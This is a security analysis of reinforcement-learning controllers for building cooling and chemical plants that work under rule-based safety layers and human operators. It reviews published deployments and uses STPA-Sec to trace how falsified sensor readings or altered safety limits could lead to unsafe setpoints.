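# Security analysis of reinforcement-learning process controllers supervised by rule-based safety layers

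## The learned controller, the rules around it and the operator

A process controller reads sensors and adjusts equipment to keep a physical process, such as the cooling of a building, within bounds. Engineers usually write its rules by hand, but some chemical plants, building cooling systems and data centres now leave part of the decision to a controller that has learned from data through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software improves its choices using the scores they earn. Conventional rules check the learned controller's commands before they reach the equipment, and a human operator can take over. A security analyst examines what can still go wrong under this arrangement when someone deliberately interferes.

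The rules or the operator often catch ordinary faults, such as a poor choice the learned controller makes when a sensor drifts. This protection depends on faults being mostly unrelated. An attacker can tamper with the one reading that the controller, the rules and the operator all rely on, or can change the rules without touching the readings.

### A small chilled-water plant

The example here is a building with a server room and several floors of offices. Two chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water, stand in its basement. Pumps send the chilled water to coils around the building, fans blow warm air across the coils, and the water comes back warmer. The chillers pass that heat to a second loop, the condenser water, which carries it to a cooling tower on the roof, where evaporation releases it into the air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*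 (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes plants of this kind, and two numbers in the example come from those plants. Each chiller accepts a temperature target between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), and the water supplied to the building may not be warmer than 45°F (about 7°C).

The chiller's target is a setpoint, the value that a lower-level control loop is meant to hold. The loop compares a measured temperature with the setpoint and adjusts a valve, a fan or a compressor until the two agree. A plant has many such loops, and they affect one another through the water and the air. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes what happens when the load rises. When an office warms up, its controller opens a damper to let in more cool air. Pressure in the duct falls, so the fan speeds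 up. More air crosses the coil and leaves it warmer, so the coil's valve opens and draws more chilled water. The chillers then work harder to hold their setpoint, and the tower fans speed up to shed the extra heat. Each loop acts only on its own reading, so a wrong reading at one point changes the flows of water and heat further along the chain.

A supervisory level above the loops chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run. In a large building it is part of the building management system, the computers that collect readings, send commands and give the operator a screen. It conventionally follows a set of written rules called the sequence of operations. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Chiller energy optimization systems versus building automation systems* gives a typical rule, which starts the next chiller if demand exceeds 90% of the running chillers' capacity or if the supply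 water exceeds its setpoint for five minutes. Other rules move a setpoint up or down as conditions change. Trane, a maker of chillers and controls, describes logic called Trim-and-Respond that resets a setpoint according to requests from several sources. In ASHRAE (2024), a request is a signal that a zone or piece of equipment needs something from the plant, so the plant acts on requests as well as temperature readings, and either can be false.

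Written rules also have flaws. Clear and complete control sequences are very difficult to write well, according to ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls*. ASHRAE (2024) corrected a sequence in Guideline 36, its collection of model sequences, that could leave the condenser-water setpoint stuck for hours after a sudden rise in load. ASHRAE says this should not happen in practice if designers follow the guideline's notes on using the sequence. Engineers put the same sort of rules around a learned controller, so the rules deserve as much scrutiny as the controller.

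### What the learned policy does

A written rule typically sets one output from one or a few variables, but the cheapest way to run a plant depends on more than that. Ahn and Mitchell (1999) used simulated data to find the air and water temperatures that minimise energy use. These temperatures shifted with the load, the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (the lowest that evaporation can reach) and the share of the load that was heat rather than moisture. Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning partly because a hand-written sequence can hardly cover all such combinations.

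The method has a small vocabulary. The state is what the controller reads, in their case 50 measurements of temperature, flow and equipment status every five minutes. The action is what it commands: twelve values, some of them setpoints and others the number of machines to run. The reward is the score, here the energy that the plant used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front. The learned policy is the function that leads from state to action, and training searches for a policy with a high total reward. With *s* for state, *a* for action and *r* for reward, the problem reads:

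maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  x ≤ aₜ ≤ y  and  c(sₜ, …, s_T) ≤ u

Here γ sets the weight of later rewards, and x, y and u are limits that the engineers choose. The first condition is an action constraint, which limits the command itself, such as "no chiller setpoint above 52°F". A program can check it from the command alone. The second is an observation constraint, which limits later readings, such as "the supply water stays at or below 45°F for the next quarter of an hour". To check it, a program must use the present readings to predict how the plant will respond. Luo and colleagues guarantee that their controller respects the action constraints, but they claim only that it will respect the observation constraints if the prediction is correct.

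At each step, their controller generates up to 100,000 commands that satisfy the action constraints. Ten neural networks predict the energy use that would follow from each command, along with the readings that must stay within limits. The controller discards the commands predicted to break a limit. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagree. One time in twenty, it picks a command whose outcome is less certain in order to learn from it.

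A policy can learn in a simulator or from logs of the real plant, but both leave gaps. Luo and colleagues had no sufficiently accurate simulator, so they started with less than a year of logs from when the conventional sequence ran the plant. Because the sequence kept making many of the same choices, the networks learned to predict from the state alone and often ignored the command, which made them unsuitable for choosing commands. The team fixed this by selecting the networks' inputs by hand and training on data from the policy's own operation. Simulators offer more variety, but Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) warn in *RL-STPA* that a policy may behave unexpectedly when the real environment differs from the simulated one, and that critical failures may lie in conditions that training never covered. A combination of falsified readings can be one such condition.

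### Why saving energy leads to the limits

A chiller moves heat from cold water to warmer water, and its compressor needs less electricity when the temperature gap is smaller. A policy can therefore often earn reward by letting the chilled water warm up and by having the tower make the condenser water colder. The reward gives no credit for keeping a margin from the permitted limits, so if 45°F is the permitted temperature that uses the least electricity, running at 43°F lowers the reward.

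Under an addendum to Guideline 36 from ASHRAE (2021), designers should set a maximum chilled-water setpoint and a minimum lift. Lift is the difference in temperature between the condenser water leaving the chiller and the chilled water supply, and it needs a minimum because most chillers require some pressure difference between their hot and cold sides. Efforts to save energy move the plant towards both limits.

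The incentive to run near the limits is weaker in some plants. *Chiller System Design and Control*, a Trane manual, notes that where pumps vary their flow, warmer chilled water raises pumping energy, often by enough to increase total energy use. Warmer water can also leave the air too humid. In such a plant, the cheapest temperature may be well inside the limits.

In the trials of Luo and colleagues, the policy at times tried to keep the supply water as warm as its 45°F limit allowed. The thermometer inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the master thermometer on the supply side, so a chiller setpoint of 45°F produced a master reading of 43°F. The policy set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements their controller discovered, which is correct if the master thermometer was right. If the chiller's thermometer was right,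 the building received water two degrees over the limit while the constraint appeared to hold. It is impossible to tell from the two readings alone which thermometer was right. A policy that has learned to correct for a drifting sensor could make the same correction in response to a falsified one.

### The safety layer and the operator

Learned policies differ in how much authority they have. Some recommend setpoints, and a person decides each time whether to enter them. Others apply new setpoints to the plant every few minutes without anyone's approval. The word "recommendation" is used for both kinds. In the two buildings where Google, DeepMind and Trane tested their controller, it sent recommendations, but the management system accepted them automatically once the operator had flipped a switch. When a policy applies its own setpoints, the rules have to stop a bad one, because no person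 reviews each setpoint as they would in an advisory system.

Those rules form the safety layer, also called the supervisor. It uses conventional logic to accept, change or reject the policy's commands before they reach the equipment. In the trials, the management system checked each action and could modify it. If the policy broke a limit by more than the tolerance, or found no permitted command, the conventional sequence took over again as the fallback controller.

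A safety layer is normally software within the plant's ordinary control system, and it may well read the same sensors as the policy. Engineers also edit limits as part of their job, so an edit is not in itself a sign of an attack. Luo and colleagues, together with Trane, relaxed several constraints on their policy after finding that they ruled out commands the conventional control sequence could use.

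A safety instrumented system is separate equipment, with its own sensor and its own means of acting, that brings a plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. It does not choose setpoints. In a chemical plant, it might cut off the feed to an overheating reactor. A cooling plant is more likely to have a simpler device with a similar role, such as the freezestat that ASHRAE describes, a long tube of refrigerant that works as a switch. If any short section of the tube gets too cold, typically 38°F (3°C), a hardwired connection can close the outdoor-air damper or stop the fan. Editing the management system's rules does not change the tube's trip temperature.

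This protection is narrow. A freezestat keeps a coil from freezing but does not protect against supply water that is too warm. Something labeled "safety" is also not necessarily separate equipment. ASHRAE uses the label for the chiller lockout, an outdoor temperature below which the plant may not run, but the lockout is a setpoint in the control sequence.

The operator is the last layer and can override the policy or end its control. Operators sometimes intervene because they don't know why the controller made a change. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Chilled water plant optimization strategies can be deployed through traditional programmed sequence* describes energy-saving setpoints "falling victim to user override" and recommends a screen that shows the valve positions behind each change. Such a screen helps only to the extent that its data are accurate. If false data mislead the policy,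 an operator with no other view of the plant will be misled too.

### A vocabulary for failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, and its extension STPA-Sec applies it to deliberate interference. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-rental company in Washington State whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device disabled them, although no part of any car had failed, and the ferries stood idle until tow trucks had cleared the decks. The *loss* here is transport, and the *hazard*, the state that leads to it, is a deck full of cars that cannot drive off. The *control structure* is a diagram of the commands and feedback between components. In this case, the device commands the car and receives a motion signal.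 The device's *process model*, its representation of the state of the world, was in effect that someone was stealing the car. Disabling the car was an *unsafe control action*, a command that leads to a hazard in a given context. (Withholding a command can also be unsafe, as can giving it at the wrong moment or for the wrong length of time.) The *loss scenario*, the causal account, is that a ferry crossing and a theft produce the same signal.

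### Two routes to an unsafe setpoint

An attacker can cause the same thing in the cooling plant while the policy and the equipment work as their makers intended. Analysts distinguish attacks that falsify inputs from attacks that alter the safety layer.

A falsified input is a reading or status signal that an attacker has changed before a controller uses it. Suppose the master thermometer reports 2°F less than the true temperature. Water at 45°F reads as 43°F, which seems colder than necessary, so the policy raises the chiller setpoint to save energy. If the safety layer checks the same thermometer, it reads 45°F and allows the command. The operator's screen also shows 45°F, but the building gets water at 47°F. Two degrees may do little harm, but a larger error on a hot afternoon could leave the servers without enough cooling. False inputs have also caused losses without an attacker. On the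 Mars Polar Lander, as Leveson and Thomas recount, the landing legs generated false touchdown signals as they unfolded, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

An attacker can alter the safety layer and leave every reading correct, by changing a limit, removing a check, or changing what the layer does with a command it rejects. If the attacker raises the supply limit from 45 to 50°F everywhere the plant stores it, a policy whose reward rises with warmer water will drift towards 50°F without any tampering with the policy itself. If the policy keeps its own copy of the old limit, loosening the safety layer's copy may change nothing for months, until the policy makes a mistake that the old limit would have caught. Tampering is more serious when the layer can rewrite commands, because the layer acts after the policy and can turn a safe setpoint into an unsafe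 one.

Both kinds of interference can trigger the chiller lockout. With the lockout set to 60°F and an outdoor temperature of 85°F, either falsifying the outdoor reading to 55°F or raising the lockout value to 90°F stops the chillers, and the server room warms up. A second, independent thermometer would expose the false reading but not the changed rule, which an engineer would find only by comparing the rules in force with an approved copy.

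## What deployed cooling and plant controllers show

Learned controllers have run live data-centre cooling since 2017 and a distillation column in Japan since 2022. Most public knowledge of them comes from the companies that built or bought them. These accounts cover architecture and savings well but contain little about deliberate interference.

### Google's data centres

From 2016, Google used a system that recommended changes to the cooling plant, and operators vetted each change and made it by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators found this too laborious and asked whether the plant could save the same energy without the manual work. Google and its sister company DeepMind then built a version that applies its own commands, which was running in several data centres by August 2018.

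Every five minutes, the system's cloud program collects a snapshot from thousands of sensors at the site. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy efficiency and temperatures. From the combinations that meet its safety constraints, the program picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends the commands to the site, where the local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

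Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them screen commands: the program discards low-confidence actions, and every command must pass two separate checks. Two others are continuous monitoring for broken constraints and constant communication between the cloud and the site. The remaining four concern giving up control. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, and it makes the transfer gradually to spare the equipment a sudden change. Conventional on-site rules are the fallback controller. An operator can leave AI control at any time, and human commands override the AI's actions.

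The cloud program checks its own choice against a list of limits that data-centre operators define, and the local control system checks it against a different list. An attacker who loosened the cloud limits would therefore still be constrained by the local ones. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the local system has its own sensors, so it is unclear how much the local check helps against a falsified input.

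Google compared energy used per ton of cooling with the plants' performance before AI control, and found that savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the controller's effect from other improvements to the plants. Google had also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which gave up some energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Because the controller's good record in 2018 was achieved under these tight limits, it is weaker evidence of how the controller would perform with a wider range.

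Sources disagree on whether the Google system used reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, call the core reinforcement-learning algorithm of their own controller "similar" to the one in Google's data centres, citing Gamble and Gao. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count the Google system without a public primary source showing that it used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to plan its next commands. The two categories also overlap in Google's own work. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, present a separate Google system as an application of reinforcement learning, despite the paper's title.

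Luo and colleagues had inside knowledge, so their description deserves some weight, but Rawat is right about the published record. The label matters little for security because, under either name, trained networks help turn sensor readings into commands, and someone who changes the readings can change the commands.

### The ensemble filter in the Trane trials

The best-documented case is the set of trials that DeepMind, Google and Trane reported in 2022. They took place at two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo and colleagues chose 50 of the 176 available readings as the policy's input, and its output was the twelve-part command described earlier. The policy had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Facility managers had never needed to write down their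 limits so exactly, so the engineers worked with them and Trane to draw up the lists for the trials.

Some limits were themselves calculated from readings. One of them capped a temperature t₁ as follows:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂))))

The other symbols stand for measurements and for values that the facility manager could change. A false measurement can therefore move a limit like this even if nobody has edited a rule.

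The controller checked the observation constraints with an ensemble of ten neural networks that shared the same design. Each network received the 50 readings and one candidate command and returned 25 predictions, one for energy use and one for each of the 24 constrained readings. For a reading with an upper limit, the network predicted the highest value the sensor would show over the next 15 minutes, and for one with a lower limit, the lowest.

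The controller then took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten predictions. For an upper limit u, it kept a candidate command *a* only if

μ(a) + α σ(a) ≤ u

with α set to 1. Suppose the supply water may not exceed 45°F. A command with a mean prediction of 44.7°F and a standard deviation of 0.2°F comes to 44.9°F and passes. One with a mean of 44.8°F and a standard deviation of 0.4°F comes to 45.2°F, so the controller discards it even though the average prediction is within the limit. The more the networks disagree, the further a command has to stay from the limit.

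The controller ranked the remaining commands by predicted energy use plus one standard deviation, which was its penalty for disagreement. In occasional exploratory steps it subtracted the standard deviation instead, which favoured commands whose energy use was uncertain. Exploratory commands had to pass the same filter, so this preference applied to uncertainty about energy use, not about the limits.

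The filter measures uncertainty only by how much the networks disagree. The networks began training with different random weights and saw the data in different orders, so they tend to disagree about situations that are rare in the data. A strange combination of false readings might also make them disagree, and so make the filter more cautious. A small, plausible error might not, because all ten networks receive the same wrong number and can agree on a wrong prediction. The networks also learn to predict sensor readings, which differ from the true temperature if the sensor is wrong. A false supply temperature would then distort both the prediction and the later reading that seems to confirm it.

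Luo and colleagues wrote rules to choose the number of chillers because the networks, which helped to choose everything else, predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A chiller was not to switch on and off more than once in two hours, so a controller that stops one has to predict whether the others can meet the cooling demand for that long.

### Checks, retraining and results

Luo and colleagues say little about what the building management system's own checks contained. Their mathematical description treats the management system as part of the environment, like the weather and the chillers, so the policy learns how the plant responds with the checks in place. If someone altered a check, the data would look as though the plant had changed. Harmless changes could look similar, and engineers made several changes during the trials to the software that turned the policy's choices into equipment commands.

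The team retrained the networks daily on all the data collected so far, so a reading falsified one day could become training data the next. Before a new version went live, the engineers relied mainly on testing whether its predictions responded sensibly to different commands. For example, they would change a chiller setpoint by half a degree and compare the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. The test had caught networks that ignored the commands altogether, but it was not designed to find tampered data.

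The team measured savings by switching the plant between the policy and the conventional sequence on alternate days. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. The policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Alternating days is a stronger design than Google's before-and-after comparison, and the conventional sequence was a fair baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trials. Each trial lasted about three months, in a season between cool and warm weather, and the savings were smaller in the hottest and busiest conditions.

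The policy met the observation constraints most of the time, at about the same rate as the conventional sequence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the trials were too short to test the safeguards one by one, so nobody can say how much the ensemble filter or the management system's checks contributed to that result.

### What went wrong in the trials

Sometimes the constraints conflicted and ruled out every command. The conventional sequence then took over, and the engineers had to work out which limits were incompatible. A falsified reading could have the same effect if it made every candidate command appear to break a limit. The plant would then switch to its fallback controller, which might well be using the same false reading.

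Other limits were so tight that both the policy and the conventional sequence broke them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct these limits. Until they did, a broken limit was weak evidence that anything was wrong with the policy, let alone that someone was interfering with it.

Sensor data was also unreliable. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it should be about the same temperature as the water in the common supply pipe. Luo and colleagues found that the two thermometers' readings drifted apart over time and that recalibration made them jump. They also found sensors that were stuck on one value, readings that were physically impossible, and measurements in different units from the limits meant to constrain them. Automatic checks caught many of these problems. Engineers found others only when they looked closely at the policy's performance, or after the management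 system had already ended AI control.

The policy learned to compensate for one such error, the two-degree mismatch between thermometers described earlier, and could do the same for a falsified reading.

### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The best-known reinforcement-learning controller in a process plant is at ENEOS Materials, formerly part of the Japanese chemical company JSR. Its Yokkaichi plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distillation. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, published in 2026, reports a talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura. Yokogawa, which developed the controller with ENEOS Materials, sponsored the coverage.

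Operators used to adjust two valves on one column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible without harming the product. The plant's ordinary control loops had not solved this problem. Sakura said the company had looked for a task that still needed people and left alone the loops that already worked.

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa introduced the controller in stages. They trained the policy on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers then examined the policy's behaviour. If they couldn't explain it, or the energy benefit was unclear, the policy went back for more training. For the next six months the policy only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. After that, it could move the valves itself.

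The first long test of direct control ran continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and the column made no off-specification product. Over the following year, the controller handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in 2023. Sakura's figure of more than four years without model-related problems therefore includes the trial period.

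Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrain the policy, and the column's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. An interlock forces equipment into a safe state or blocks a command when a preset condition is met. Operators can also stop the policy and return to conventional control.

Control Global does not give the details needed to judge how much protection the other barriers add. If someone falsified the level reading that the policy uses, an interlock with its own sensor could still act, but one that shares the policy's sensor might not. The fallback is also less automatic than in a cooling plant, because people used to do this job by hand. It depends partly on whether operators could resume manual control after years of automatic control.

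### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

The results from Google and Trane are old, and newer evidence is uneven. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a 2026 review, concludes that deployment evidence "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

Meta (2026) says that its cooling controller began as an experiment but "isn't one anymore". The company trains the policy in a simulator that models the weather, server load and cooling equipment, so the policy can make its early mistakes there. In a pilot, the controller reduced the supply fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) had already reported these savings for a pilot region and said that the company had used AI to set airflow since 2021. The 2026 statement is evidence that Meta has moved past the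 pilot, but the measured savings still come from the pilot.

Second-hand accounts are harder to use. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, says that Google and Meta use AI-based cooling control in live operation. Its figure of up to 30% for Google matches the one Google published in 2018. It also says that Meta's AI adjusts water temperatures, chillers and pumps, but Meta's own accounts of its reinforcement learning concern airflow. These could be different systems, or Uptime's summary could be wrong.

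*Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) describes a policy that learned from the logs of a large working data centre and then controlled its air-cooling units directly. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21%, with no reported violation of the safety or operating limits.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a safety layer that rejected any thermostat setpoint below 17°C in a house. The paper claims that the house therefore could not fall to an unsafe temperature, whatever the policy did. That claim is too strong, because the rule limits only the setpoint. If the thermostat's thermometer read 4°C too high, a permitted setpoint of 17°C would leave the room at 13°C.

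*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account. It describes a policy that calculates valve positions for a hotel's air-conditioning units on a small computer inside the building. Since 19 September 2026, the policy has run for 104 units in shadow mode, which means the system records its choices but doesn't carry them out. The authors claim no energy savings or comfort improvements yet, and say only a trial with real control could establish them.

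The hotel's safety layer has no learned components. It limits changes in a valve command to 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a fully open valve needs at least 50 minutes to close. This gives staff time to notice a fault, but a false reading that lasted an hour could still close the valve. Once the policy controls a unit, the system is meant to return the unit to shadow mode if the measured violation rate reaches 60%. That threshold is high, and the fallback depends on an accurate measurement.

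Ali and colleagues also protect a separate program that forecasts temperatures and learns from every new reading. Five checks, or "gates", stand between each reading and the program. Among other things, these handle missing or impossible values and limit how far one bad reading can change what the program has learned. Ali and colleagues note that a wrong reading within the permitted range still gets through once. They argue that its effect then fades, but this assumes that genuine readings follow. An attacker could keep supplying plausible false ones. They treat bad readings as faults and do not consider this case.

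Testing in the hotel project also revealed that the status labels for 78 of the 104 units showed the policy as active while the system was withholding the policy's commands. The error did no harm because the tests caught it before live use. An operator who relied on such a label would be wrong about what was controlling the valve.

### The architectures compared

The table sets out the four systems with the fullest public descriptions. "Not stated" means that the published account leaves the point open.

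| System | Where the policy runs | Who sets the limits | Which sensors the layers share | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | In the cloud | Operators define the cloud program's list; the local control system has its own | Not stated for the local check | On-site rules, with automatic transfer to a neutral state after a violation |
| Trane trials, 2022 | Outside the building management system, which receives its commands | Facility managers, Trane and the developers together; the management system has further checks | The policy and its filter use the same readings; not stated for the management system's checks | The conventional sequence of operations |
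| ENEOS Materials column, as described in 2026 | Not stated | Rule-based limits, authors not stated; existing alarms and interlocks remain | Not stated | Conventional control, which operators can restore |
| Hotel, 2026 | On a computer in the building | The developers, as fixed rules | The forecaster and the policy receive the same readings; the rate limit needs only the last command | The existing building controls, which still run the valves |

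All four deployments keep conventional control available and put fixed rules between the policy and the equipment. The largest gap in the table is in the sensor column, because none of the accounts gives that information in full. An analyst needs it to tell whether one falsified input could defeat several layers at once.

Where the policy runs affects what an attacker could interfere with. Google's system depends on sending data to the cloud and receiving commands back, but the list of limits stays on site. In the hotel, the policy and its safety rules run on the same computer, so someone who can alter one might be able to alter the other. The separate program that sends commands to the building controls also runs on that computer.

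### What self-reported success leaves open

None of these four accounts describes a test against deliberate interference. Google's mechanisms, the Trane filter and the hotel's gates all address errors and faults. Companies may have run security tests without publishing them, and a trade-press report of a conference talk would be unlikely to mention one. But there are no public measurements of how any of these controllers behaves when someone falsifies a reading or changes a limit.

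Long operation without trouble is evidence that ordinary faults are rare, but a short trial is weaker evidence than it may seem. If operator takeovers happened at random, 35 days without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every twelve days. Four years without a problem would lower that bound to about one every sixteen months. Neither calculation applies to an attacker, who does not act at random and could wait for a hot afternoon or a day when a chiller is out for repair.

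Savings figures also need checking, especially when they come from the developers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 paper, notes that critics faulted Google's early claim of a 40% reduction in cooling energy for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. In *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a Malaysian data centre and reported that better cooling control would save 200 kilotons of carbon emissions a year. That figure can't be right for this site, whose computers have a capacity of 18,350 kW. Running at full power all year, they would cause about 122 kilotons at the emission rate the paper uses, and cooling normally needs less electricity than the computers do.

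Rawat proposes a useful standard for claims of deployment. A report should document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how the developers measured its effects. He finds that the Trane work provides these details, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. The standard does not require a security test.

Another weakness of reports that a controller stayed within its limits is that they usually rely on the plant's own sensors. In the Trane trials, a master thermometer that read too low could have made the records falsely show compliance. Ali and colleagues avoid this problem when measuring energy savings by comparing metered energy with a baseline that uses no signal from the policy or the forecaster. None of the four accounts describes an equally independent measurement for a safety limit.

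## Modelling the policy, the safety layer and the operator as nested controllers

No public test shows how these controllers respond to deliberate interference, so an analyst has to work out on paper how interference could make a plant unsafe. Conventional computer security gives only part of the answer because, as Fleming notes in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec*, it developed around pure information systems rather than systems that can change the physical world.

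Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec as an addition to conventional security work. A team of security specialists, operating staff and experts in the field works from the top down, starting with the losses it wants to prevent. It then identifies the vulnerable states that could lead to those losses and looks for ways to keep the system out of them. Young and Leveson examine the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state, rather than treating the threat that exploited that state as the proximate cause of the loss.

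The cooling plant's reliance on one shared thermometer is such a state, and either a drifting sensor or an attacker can expose it. Leveson (2020) goes further and proposes one definition that covers both safety and security, partly to widen security work beyond keeping intruders out.

### Losses and hazards in the example plant

The analysis starts with three losses:

- L-1: The servers shut down or suffer damage.
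- L-2: A chiller or a coil suffers damage.
- L-3: The plant wastes energy.

Each of these hazards would lead to the loss in brackets in some worst-case environment:

- H-1: The chilled water removes less heat than the server room produces (L-1).
- H-2: A coil is close to freezing, or a chiller runs below its minimum lift (L-2).
- H-3: The plant cools more than the building needs (L-3).

Leveson and Thomas warn against naming component faults as hazards, so "the master thermometer reads low" is a possible cause of H-1 and does not belong on the list of hazards. If the analyst had worded H-1 as "the master thermometer reads above 45°F", an attacker who falsified that reading would have removed the hazard from the analysis while the server room went on warming.

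The worst-case environment here is a hot afternoon with the servers busy, which is a realistic assumption when an attacker can choose the day.

### The control structure

The next step is to diagram which controllers command which others. Leveson and Thomas place controllers with more authority higher in the diagram, with commands running down and feedback running up. An arrow shows only that a command or reading can travel that way, so the recipient may still disobey the command and the reading may be false.

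*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses an aircraft with a similar arrangement. In the hypothetical flight test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a plane into formation behind another. A safety filter changes the network's commands if they would cause a collision or take the plane out of its permitted airspace. A separate monitor ends the test if the plane leaves a restricted range of speeds, angles and loads, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time. Hobbs and colleagues describe their work as the first STPA of a neural-network controller bounded by such a filter.

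The operator is at the top of the cooling plant's control hierarchy. The safety layer is next, because it can override the policy's commands and selects whether the policy or the fallback controller runs the plant. Those two controllers share the level below it. The local loops are below them, and the chillers, pumps, fans and valves are at the bottom.

An engineer edits the safety layer's limits, and a vendor retrains the policy and installs new versions. Both also belong in the diagram because their changes to these controllers can affect the water temperature weeks later.

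| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Overrides the policy, restores it, or enters setpoints by hand | Readings, alarms and status labels on the screen; calls from people in the building | Who controls the plant, and whether the building is cool enough |
| Safety layer | Passes, changes or rejects the policy's commands; switches to the fallback controller | The policy's commands and the plant's readings | Whether a command is permitted and the plant is within its limits |
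| Learned policy | Temperature setpoints and the number of machines to run | Readings every five minutes | How energy use and temperatures will respond to each command |
| Fallback controller | The same kinds of command, from written rules | The readings and requests that its rules mention | The present load, and which machines are running |
| Local loops | Valve positions, fan speeds and compressor speeds | Usually one measured value each | The gap between that value and the setpoint |
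| Engineer | Limits, checks and replacement values in the safety layer | Logs, alarms and complaints | Which rules are in force, and which ones the plant needs |
| Vendor | New versions of the policy | Logged readings and commands; test results | How the plant behaves, and whether the new version is better |

The table already shows gaps in feedback. The safety layer can change a setpoint, but the policy's row includes no report of the change, so the policy can detect it only through its effect on the plant. The engineer's row includes no report of the rules actually in force. Unless the safety layer supplies one, the engineer's process model is just the last version of the rules that he or she approved.

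### Unsafe control actions

Leveson and Thomas recommend describing each unsafe control action by its controller, type of error, command, context and hazard. The context is essential because the same command, such as raising the chiller setpoint, is sensible on a mild morning but dangerous when the servers are busy and the water is already warm.

They recognise four types of error and claim that there are no others. A command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction counts as the "given" type. The fourth type, wrong duration, applies only to commands that persist, as they do here because the plant holds a setpoint until a new one replaces it.

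| Controller | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Held too long or ended too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Does not start the second chiller when the heat load rises (H-1) | Lowers the condenser-water setpoint when the chiller is already at its minimum lift (H-2) | Lowers the chiller setpoint only after the server room has begun to overheat (H-1) | Keeps a mild morning's setpoint into a hot afternoon (H-1) |
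| Safety layer | Does not reject a setpoint too warm for the present load (H-1) | Replaces a safe setpoint with a warmer one (H-1) | Switches to the fallback controller too late for it to recover the temperature (H-1) | Returns control to the policy before the water has cooled (H-1) |
| Operator | Does not override the policy when the water is too warm (H-1) | Replaces a sound setpoint with a warmer one (H-1) | Overrides the policy after servers have begun to shut down (H-1) | Leaves a cold manual setpoint in force overnight (H-3) |

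An engineer should keep the policy's row even if the safety layer is expected to catch those errors. Leveson and Thomas reject using a safeguard to justify such a deletion, because the safeguard may fail or prove insufficient. In a security analysis, an attacker may also have changed the safeguard.

For each of the twelve cells, the analyst then asks two questions about how interference could produce the action, making 24 in all. The first is which reading, if false, would make the command look correct. The second is which rule, if changed, would produce the command or let it through. For example, the operator might fail to override because the screen shows a falsified temperature or because an alarm limit has been raised.

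The engineer and the vendor should have their own rows in the table. For example, an engineer who relaxes a limit for a test and forgets to restore it has left a command in place too long, and a vendor who doesn't retrain the policy after a chiller is replaced has failed to issue a command that was needed.

### Three loss scenarios

An attacker can keep the policy from starting the second chiller by falsifying one status signal, so that this chiller appears to be running when it is off. In the policy's process model, both chillers are then running and there is none left to start. As the load rises, the first chiller reaches full capacity and the supply water warms.

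Every thermometer is correct, so the safety layer detects that the water has passed its limit and switches to the fallback controller. The fallback controller is programmed to start the next chiller if the supply water stays too warm for five minutes, but it reads the same status signal, which shows no other chiller available. The operator sees warm water and two running chillers, and may spend the next half hour looking for a fault in the pumps.

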